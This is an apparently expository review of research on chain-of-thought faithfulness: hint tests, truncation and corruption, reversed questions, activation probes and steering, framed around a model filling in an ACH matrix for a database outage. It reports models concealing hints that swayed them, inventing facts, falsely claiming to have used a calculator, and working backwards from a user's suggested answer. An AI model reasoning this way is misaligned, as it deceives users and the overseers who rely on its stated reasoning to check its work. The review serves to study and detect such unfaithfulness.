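For a reasoning model, the reply to a prompt x has a hidden part h and a visible part v, and its probability is p(h | x) × p(v | x, h). A user who asks for the matrix before the conclusion fixes only the order of v, and h may already contain the verdict. A proof by He and colleagues also shows that when a model answers immediately after its chain of thought, a single shallow computation could recover the answer from the prompt and the finished chain. The visible matrix may then be only a write-up of a verdict the model had already reached.

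A write-up can still be fair, because the model may have weighed the evidence properly in its hidden reasoning. Hazra and colleagues read the visible reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and found that it tried possibilities and backtracked when they failed. A model working like this could first suspect the update, then notice the 40 unharmed machines and reject that explanation. The developers of other top reasoning models either hid the reasoning or showed it only in a web interface, which made such checks difficult.

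One prompt can produce many ratings of this general kind. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) had models work out from a single prompt which statements in a set were consistent, inconsistent or unrelated, and reported promising results for reasoning models. The statements were artificial, such as "the living room is hot", so the models had no obvious reason to favour any particular conclusion.

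Staging gives a reasoning model a separate hidden chain of thought for each call. If each of the 18 calls in the database case includes the full failure report, the model can work through the whole incident in every call and reach a conclusion before it rates that call's one cell.

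## Behavioural tests of whether stated reasoning produced the answer

An ACH matrix written after a hidden analysis may only record what the model has already concluded. The same could be true of any reasoning a model writes. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the model. Some plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Others cut or alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or ask a question and its reverse to see whether the answers contradict each other.

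The doubt matters because people often read a chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset and estimated that 244 of them also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The feature changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. In the database case, the words "probably the update again" in the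 failure report would be a hint of this kind.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the summary in *Lie to Me*, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

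*Lie to Me* repeats the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, and a case counted only if the model switched to that answer. There were 10,276 such cases. The share in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size.

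One of the hints told the model that in an earlier conversation it had chosen a particular answer, which was in fact wrong. This hint is the closest to single-prompt ACH, where a model reads its own earlier remarks. It changed the answer in 650 of 5,976 runs, or about 11%, whereas a supposedly leaked answer key did so in about 54%. But when the supposed earlier answer did sway a model, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any hint written as text, so a reader would usually have missed the influence.

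How often models acknowledge a hint in their reasoning depends heavily on how researchers measure it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, which used more explicit hints and a different judge. Even on the same 10,276 cases, one automatic classifier found acknowledgment in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. In both studies, hints still changed many answers without appearing in the reasoning.

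### An unmentioned hint can still work through the reasoning

Reasoning that leaves out a hint can still have helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought is a short summary of a very large computation, and that a summary can be incomplete without being false. For example, a model might read the hint "probably the update again", write a longer argument about the update's timing because of it, and blame the update because of that argument, without ever mentioning the hint.

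The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. In those cases, they then replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. At least where the answer changed, the model had been using reasoning that the hint test would have dismissed.

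To find out how a hint reaches the answer, they compared two routes. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives prompt x and reasoning c. Write x_h for the prompt with the hint and c_h for the reasoning that the model wrote after reading it. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the answer's probability when the hint is added to the prompt but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the original reasoning is replaced with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. In an invented example, a model names the update as the cause with probability 0.30 in the original condition, 0.45 with only the hint added, and 0.55 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect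 effect is 0.25, so more of the hint's influence comes through the written reasoning.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. When the hint was an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits a model that takes the answer and then writes a justification. But for Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

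These results are good evidence that written reasoning can affect a model's answer. They are less reassuring for someone using ACH, because the reasoning can do so by carrying a bias from the case file into the verdict without mentioning it. That is one form of the problem practitioners complain about, in which early text slants what follows.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint. For the professor hint, one model reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But a chance of about 13% per answer would be enough to produce 90% over 16 answers, and most users read only one. Only 36% of the mentions flagged by their automatic judge were real, and it found only 31% of the real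 ones. They repeated the three-dots test using only chains that contained no word from the hint, and the findings held.

### Reasoning that the task requires

A model can use most of these hints, such as "a professor thinks the answer is A", without writing anything about them, so the hint tests may reveal little about reasoning that a model has to write down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It wrote maths questions that the models could not solve and supplied 131 clues, ranging from plain statements of the answer to puzzles. In one clue, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and the model has to solve it and add four.

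METR estimated how confidently Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B could work out each clue without a chain of thought. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without one, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. The three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for all the models, which could explain many of the cases in those tests where a model did not mention the clue.

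This very low figure depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. A model counted as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of decoding it. In METR's example, a model that claims to have seen some numbers in a dream, and then multiplies and adds them as the clue requires, is faithful. Models did not reliably say they were using a clue, which is a stricter test, even when the clues were complex. METR also had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues at all, and it acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often.

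The finding applies to some parts of ACH more than others. If the engineers' evidence includes a chain of dependent log entries, a model that gets the sequence right has probably written down much of the work. But deciding whether 40 unharmed machines count against a faulty update takes little calculation. A slant in that rating is more like the professor's opinion than the brainteaser, and a model could easily leave out what caused it.

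### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A hint test shows what a chain of thought leaves out. Researchers test whether the chain affects the answer by changing the chain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains for each question, with an average length of four sentences. In one test, they cut each chain off at every sentence boundary, starting before the first sentence, and made the model answer from what was left. In another, they inserted a mistake into the chain and let the model continue from there.

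The table gives their results for four tasks. The last two columns show how often the intervention changed the answer, averaged over the places where they applied it. A value near zero means the answer hardly depended on the reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
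| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science. This difference fits the theoretical limits on what a model can work out before it writes. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies on written reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

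On the logic questions, the chain of reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. An ACH matrix could likewise influence a verdict without making it more accurate.

Lanham and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the accuracy gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone wasn't responsible. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the phrasing.

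They found that larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that the 13-billion-parameter model was the most faithful in this family, ahead of both smaller and larger ones, and examines whether the pattern holds in other families. As its title suggests, this measure of faithfulness is hard to separate from ability. A strong model that already knows the answer will give it even if its reasoning is cut short, so it will look unfaithful.

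### Where the answer settles in a long chain

Reasoning models usually write far more than four sentences of reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the cutting test to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. After each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence.

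Confidence usually jumped in one place. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to a set of competition problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Where the jump occurred depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Both then kept writing, often with phrases that sounded like doubt or rechecking, while the answer stayed the same.

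Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on harder problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later steps therefore mattered much less than the earlier ones, but they still had some effect, since the model changed its answer in 28% of runs when half of their numbers were altered.

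In many of the solutions, the model became confident before the jump in one or more answers that it later dropped, and these solutions were more than twice as long as the rest. This is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint about single-prompt ACH, in which the model keeps its first answer. But it doesn't show how often a model has settled on an answer before it starts reasoning, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. It does show that a model can change its answer for a while and then continue to discuss evidence that no longer affects its answer. If that happens halfway through an ACH matrix, the remaining rows could look as careful as the first ones but have little effect on the verdict.

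*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a similar split across eight open-weight models and seven benchmarks. Cutting the late steps removed only padding when the model had settled on an answer early, but removed useful computation when it was still working the answer out. The second half of a chain is therefore not always dispensable.

### A problem with corruption tests

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) traced a flaw in corruption tests to the line that states the answer. Many test sets contain worked solutions ending in a sentence such as "The answer is 24". If a researcher corrupts the last third of a solution, including that sentence, the model may just copy the wrong number. The final steps then look crucial even if the earlier ones contained all the reasoning that produced the answer.

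Garcia deleted only the answer line from the solutions to 300 school arithmetic problems. For a model with 3 billion parameters, corrupting the end of the solution cut accuracy by 76 percentage points when the answer line was present and by 4 points when it was deleted.

In another test, Garcia gave the models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with about 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line almost every time, but Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30% of the time, and a Qwen model with 32 billion only about 1% of the time. If a person or program feeds a finished matrix back to a small model, a verdict line at the bottom could therefore outweigh all the ratings above it. Current large models are probably much less prone to this, at least when the correct answer is easy to calculate.

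Garcia also checked the models while they wrote their own solutions and found that they had settled on the answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. This seems to conflict with the early jumps in Gemma 4, but the two studies used different models, problems and definitions of settling. Neither rate can be applied to an incident report.

### A model trained to reason after the fact

All these tests infer post-hoc reasoning from its effects. To check whether such an inference works, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a model to do it on purpose. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think and three kinds of problem: putting binary strings into alternating order, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. They gave the model 5,000 training examples of each kind, with the correct answer already in the prompt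 and a full chain of reasoning for it to reproduce. (Later experiments that put a conclusion in front of a model look at what this does to its judgement.)

They tested the model with three measures, each based on how an intervention changes the probability of its original answer. One rewords the reasoning and another replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. The third, Necessity, removes it. If p is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and q the probability without it, then

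Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Necessity is zero if removing the reasoning makes no difference and approaches one if the answer becomes very unlikely without it. It separated the post-hoc model from a model trained on the same solutions without the answers more clearly as training continued. The other two measures were better at detecting different faults, such as reasoning written in a code.

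The test's design partly explains this success. When Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, they left the correct answer in its prompt, but the comparison model's prompt did not contain the answer. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, got only 15% to 18% of these problems right without reasoning, so almost any model would look less dependent on its reasoning if the prompt contained the answer. The experiment confirms that Necessity responds when an answer is available in advance, but someone running ACH needs to detect a leaning that nobody wrote into the prompt.

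The formula can also mislead when a model is nearly certain. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.90, Necessity is about 0.83, even though the model would still almost always give the same answer. A high score can therefore mean that the reasoning made the model slightly more confident in a verdict it already favoured.

Users who can see only a model's replies cannot calculate these probabilities, and asking the model to answer without reasoning may not work, especially for an open-ended question such as "What brought the database down?" *Thinking Inertia* (2026) switched off the thinking mode in six models and found that visible reasoning persisted, more often on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones.

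### Asking a question and its reverse

Hints and edited chains are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for post-hoc reasoning in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, then swapped the two things and asked again, so exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

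In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the paper's printed example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either standard might be acceptable on its own, but the model switched standards and so gave the same answer to both questions.

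The full test covered 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 then-current models, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

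The reasoning models' low rates are encouraging, but more reasoning did not always help. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose slightly. The model had declined to answer some questions for lack of information with the smaller budget, but invented reasons for an answer with the larger one.

These rates also depend on the choice of questions. Earlier versions of the work reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That is higher than the best models' rates, so differences among those models may mean little.

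A less suspicious explanation is that rewording a question makes a model recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues found this hard to rule out in about half of the unfaithful pairs, where the model changed a fact, such as a film's release date, but not its argument. But in a median of 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. They also report signs of the bias inside the model before it began to reason.

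Arcuschin and colleagues also tested six models from three developers on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried a single example that failed, claimed to have checked carefully, and ruled out every remaining case. Its final answer was correct. For all three developers, models with extended reasoning took such shortcuts less often than comparable models without it.

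*From Perception to Integration* (2026) tested four models that can read images on pairs of changed questions and found that thinking made all four more consistent. The models did not reliably answer correctly when they were stopped before reasoning. This agrees with METR's finding that some tasks need the written steps, though it doesn't rule out that the models committed early to a wrong answer.

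### What the visible reply leaves out

Most users of a reasoning model see its reply but not its chain of thought. In the *Lie to Me* experiments, the chain of thought mentioned the hint far more often than the reply did. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, and searched the chain of thought and the reply for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

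Models varied widely in how often their replies left out a hint they had followed. GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times, and none of those replies contained a relevant word, although 93% of the chains of thought did. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its reply in 19.6% of cases. The kind of hint also mattered. When models agreed with a professor, their replies mentioned it fairly often, but when they followed an answer presented as their own earlier one, the relevant words appeared only in the hidden reasoning in 72.2% of cases.

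Searching for words is a crude method, and the true gap could be smaller than the one Young measured. The list for the earlier-answer hint includes "consistent", which a model may well write for other reasons, and a hidden chain is usually much longer than a reply, so it has more chances to contain a match. Still, the method can't easily explain why none of the 819 replies contained a match.

Replies also drop much of the weighing of alternatives. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps of several reasoning models by type and found that evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the hidden reasoning and 5.4% of those in the visible output. A reply is meant to be a short solution, so the omission isn't dishonest. But a reader of an ACH matrix wants to see the steps that tend to be left out, such as those where the model discounted evidence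 that didn't fit.

A reply also does not always summarise the reasoning before it. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) gave models an image together with a false statement about it. Sometimes a model accepted the false statement in its hidden reasoning but gave a different final answer. When that happened, the model usually started the task again in its reply and answered from the image. A visible matrix could therefore be a fair summary of the hidden analysis, a selective one, or a fresh attempt, and a user who sees only the matrix cannot tell which.

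### Applying the tests to an ACH matrix

None of these experiments used an ACH matrix. Most used questions with one correct answer, and they measured whether the reasoning affected the model's answer. The dispute about ACH concerns the reasoning itself, because a model would fit evidence to its conclusion when filling in the matrix cells.

The difference is clearest in a tool such as ACH-Grounding, where ordinary code calculates the ranking from the matrix. Without the matrix there is no ranking, so the matrix passes any test of necessity, but the model could still have slanted every cell towards the faulty update. Conversely, a model that writes its own verdict might ignore a matrix whose ratings are all fair. Removing the matrix would show the engineers that the model had ignored it, but not whether the ratings were fair.

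*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is closer to the task of rating evidence. It tested how models judge sources that differ in how scientific they sound and in whether their numbers make sense. The models responded to a methodical style but hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. This was true of all four models that were compared with thinking on and off, so written reasoning neither caused the error nor corrected it in this test. If a model misjudges evidence this way, asking it to reason at greater length before filling in each cell may not help.

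The reversal test is the easiest to adapt, because probability theory limits how an item and its opposite can count. For any hypothesis H and item of evidence E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The probability of H before seeing the evidence is the average of its probabilities after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so E and its opposite cannot both support H. In the earlier invented figures, the 40 identical machines had a 10% chance of staying unharmed if the update was faulty and a 90% chance if an intruder did the damage. If the two explanations start out equally likely, finding the machines unharmed lowers the probability of a faulty update from 50% to 10%. Finding them harmed would have raised it to 90%. The two outcomes were equally likely in advance, so these probabilities average to the original 50%.

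An engineer could put both versions to a model in separate conversations. If the model rates harm to the other machines as strong support for a faulty update but rates their survival as neutral, its ratings contradict each other. Coarse ratings can hide a small effect, but not one this large. The check needs no access to the model's hidden reasoning, and it works even when nobody knows what brought the database down. A contradiction would show that at least one rating is wrong, but a careless model could make the same mistake without favouring the update.

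## Reading and changing the answer inside the model before it reasons

Anyone who has a model's parameters can examine its hidden states, also called activations, to check directly whether it favours the faulty update. These are the lists of numbers the model computes for every token. If the activations at the end of the prompt already predict the answer, the model had at least a leaning before it wrote anything. Researchers can then alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

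### Predicting a yes or no before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso read and changed the answer inside the model before it reasoned. They used two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from clues about the order of some objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

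The probe read the activations at that last colon. To build it, the researchers let a model reason through 500 questions and sorted the activations by the answer the model eventually gave. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

This difference-of-means probe scores a new question by the cosine of the angle between w and the question's activations x:

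score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Suppose each list of activations has only two numbers, instead of a thousand or more, and the averages are (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no. Then w is (2, −1). A question with activations (4, 1) scores 0.76 and one with activations (1, 3) scores −0.14, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to end in a yes.

Cox and colleagues tested the probes on 500 new questions and measured the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model later answers yes than to one it later answers no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the range of AUC across the five models and their averages on three other measurements.

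| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by a planted wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0 points | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 6% | 32% |

On most tasks the AUC was above 0.9, so the final answer was easy to predict before the model had written any reasoning. Logical deduction was the exception. Reasoning also raised accuracy most on that task, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models reached those answers during the reasoning.

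That explanation fits the averages better than the individual models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC of the five, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The 2B model was right only 62% of the time, so its answers may have been hard to predict because it was partly guessing. A low AUC is therefore not enough to show that the written reasoning produced the answer.

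A gain in accuracy with reasoning doesn't show that the model reached its answer while reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B got 75% of the anachronism questions right without reasoning and 87% with it, yet its probe reached an AUC of 1.000 before the reasoning began. The worked examples in the no-reasoning prompt also contained no reasoning, so the model may have learned how to read the question from the fuller examples in the other prompt and then had little left to work out.

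### A readable answer can still change

For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed its answer no more than 20% of the time. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, at 52%.

The researchers also had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. These edits changed more than half of the answers on the anachronism task in every model. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its answer in 6% of cases when its reasoning was removed and in 78% when the reasoning was edited. Its answer could be read before it reasoned and rarely depended on having the reasoning, but a contrary argument usually changed it.

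A model that leans towards the update when it reads the failure report could therefore still drop that explanation if the matrix contained strong evidence against it. However, GPT-5 wrote the contrary arguments in this experiment. In single-prompt ACH, the model fills in the matrix itself, and if it already favours the update, it may leave out the evidence that would change its verdict. The test also covered only initially correct answers, so it doesn't measure how firmly models hold wrong ones.

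### Pushing the answer the other way

To see whether the direction w affects the answer or merely predicts it, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote:

x̃ = x + αw

They made this change, called steering, at every token after the prompt, in the layer where the probe had worked best. A positive α pushes the answer towards yes and a negative one towards no.

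Any large push can damage a model, and a damaged model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will switch its answer about half the time. As a control, the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. The share of answers changed by these pushes levelled off at around 50%. Steering along w changed more answers for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models, which withstood random pushes better.

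The reasoning that accompanied the changed answers sometimes contained invented facts. In one sports question, a model originally stated a true premise and correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. When pushed towards yes, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them. One model repeated from the question that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

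Such clean examples were in the minority. GPT-5-mini sorted the steered reasoning by whether its premises were true and whether its conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200 cases, 47 had false premises that supported the answer, 40 had true premises that did not, and 108 had both faults. It labelled the other five sound, which Cox and colleagues count as mistakes. When it sorted the same cases again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

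The Messi example still resembles the worst form of evidence fitting, in which a model alters a fact to suit a verdict. It shows that pushing a model towards an answer can change its supporting claims as well as the answer. But the researchers supplied the push and kept applying it while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from making the word "yes" more likely at the end. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final answer.

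They also translated the probe directions into words by passing them through the model's output stage. The results were mostly noise but included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social questions. The probe may therefore detect a general impression of the sentence, which is enough to predict a yes or no, rather than a separate record of a decision.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed few answers on any task, hardly more than random pushes did. They suggest that such models compute their answers mostly in the written chain of thought, which would make the results from the smaller models a poor guide to current systems. Failed steering is weak evidence for this, though. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) steered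 a different model on 400 puzzles without changing any answers. They had decided to interpret the results only if steering changed some answers, so they drew no conclusion.

### Working backwards from a supplied answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from an answer without any steering. They broke down the model's activity into features, each of which responds to a concept such as a particular number, and graphed how the features influenced one another.

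When one problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64 and working forwards from there. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers concluded that it was probably guessing, but acknowledged that their method could have missed something.

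The researchers then gave Haiku the cosine problem again, adding that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, Haiku had to multiply it by 5. It divided the user's 4 by 5 and reported 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5, or dividing by 5, Haiku's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new one. On the square root problem, Haiku computed the root of 64 as 8 whatever the user suggested.

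This is direct evidence that a model can choose an intermediate step because of the conclusion it leads to. However, the researchers tested only a handful of problems, picked with a likely result in mind, and couldn't explain with their method why Haiku paid attention to the hint. Haiku worked backwards only on problems where it couldn't work forwards. A cosine has one correct value, so a value chosen to fit the hint is easy to expose, whereas a slanted rating for the 40 unharmed machines would leave no obvious error.

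### When the answer appears in a long chain

For reasoning models, researchers can also repeat the measurement throughout the chain of thought. Boppana, Ma and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). Their probe combined the activations from the whole chain up to a given point, because probes that read a single token did little better than chance. They compared its predictions with those of another language model that read only the text so far.

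On MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe predicted the final answer accurately from the start, long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 chains by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On the harder GPQA science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose at almost the same rate as the accuracy of the model reading the text, which suggests that the written steps were contributing to the answer.

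One of the recall questions asked what people meant by "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90% throughout. The reasoning reads much like a fair comparison of hypotheses, but the comparison had no visible effect on the model's preference.

In another chain, by contrast, the model abandoned the answer it first favoured. The question was what a line of Python 3 code would print, and that answer would have been right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in it reached 90% after the model had considered each option. The model then identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. This should not have happened if a strong early preference forced the reasoning to fit it.

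In the chains that were confident throughout, the model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation less than half as often per step as in the other chains. Such remarks are therefore a sign of real uncertainty, although they also appeared in some confident chains. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between the remarks and the shifts in the probe. Which came first varied with the model, the questions and the method of measurement.

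They also found that the larger a DeepSeek model was, the better a probe could predict its MMLU answers at the start. A large model may be able to answer from memory a question that a small model has to work through. A stronger model could thus be more likely to settle on an answer early when the kind of incident is familiar, though that answer would also be right more often.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer without a probe by making Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B models answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of it. The first answer never changed in 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. It never changed in 8% to 31% of mathematics problems with numerical answers, or in 87% to 99% of tasks that involved choosing a software tool.

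Their headline figure for one model, that the answer changed in only 32% of cases, is an average over these very different tasks. An unchanged answer can also mean that the model checked its first idea properly and found it correct. The figures do show that reasoning neither always preserves the first answer nor always changes it, since it left most tool choices untouched and changed most numerical answers.

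In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the sharpest contrast between tasks. They trained probes on 12 tasks, including one in which a model counts how often a digit occurs and says whether the total is odd or even. After Qwen3-32B had counted all but the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, it was 0.94. This fits the limits on what a model can work out without writing down its steps.

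On general-knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues could read an answer inside the model almost at once, but it was rough. On nearly all tasks, the answer their probe read at the start was less accurate than the one the same model gave when asked to reply without reasoning. They describe this early answer as a gist that comes from matching patterns. For the engineers, "an update went in just before the crash" would be such a gist.

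Scalena and colleagues ran the cutting experiments that located the point where a model's confidence jumps. They found that difficulty mattered less than model family. Their results conflict with the others less than they seem to, because the researchers left out questions that a model could answer without reasoning, where early answers are most common. They also trained a probe to tell a temporary guess from a final one. It worked well overall, but for some combinations of model and task it signalled a final answer too early in about a fifth of chains.

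### More than two possible answers

Yes-or-no questions make an early answer unusually easy to find. A single impression, such as "implausible", is enough to answer the question, and the probe only has to separate two groups. An ACH prompt may involve three or even seven hypotheses, and the model often has to generate them first.

Han and colleagues used puzzles designed without surface cues to the right answer, with about five candidate answers on average. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them by writing out its reasoning. At the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning, a probe picked the eventual answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing.

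They also found a reason why probing a model while it fills in a matrix could mislead. They read the activations just before the model named a candidate that it would later reject. A probe trained to predict the name about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, but one trained to predict the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. If a probe on the database case detected "faulty update" halfway through the matrix, it might mean only that the model was about to write those words in the next cell.

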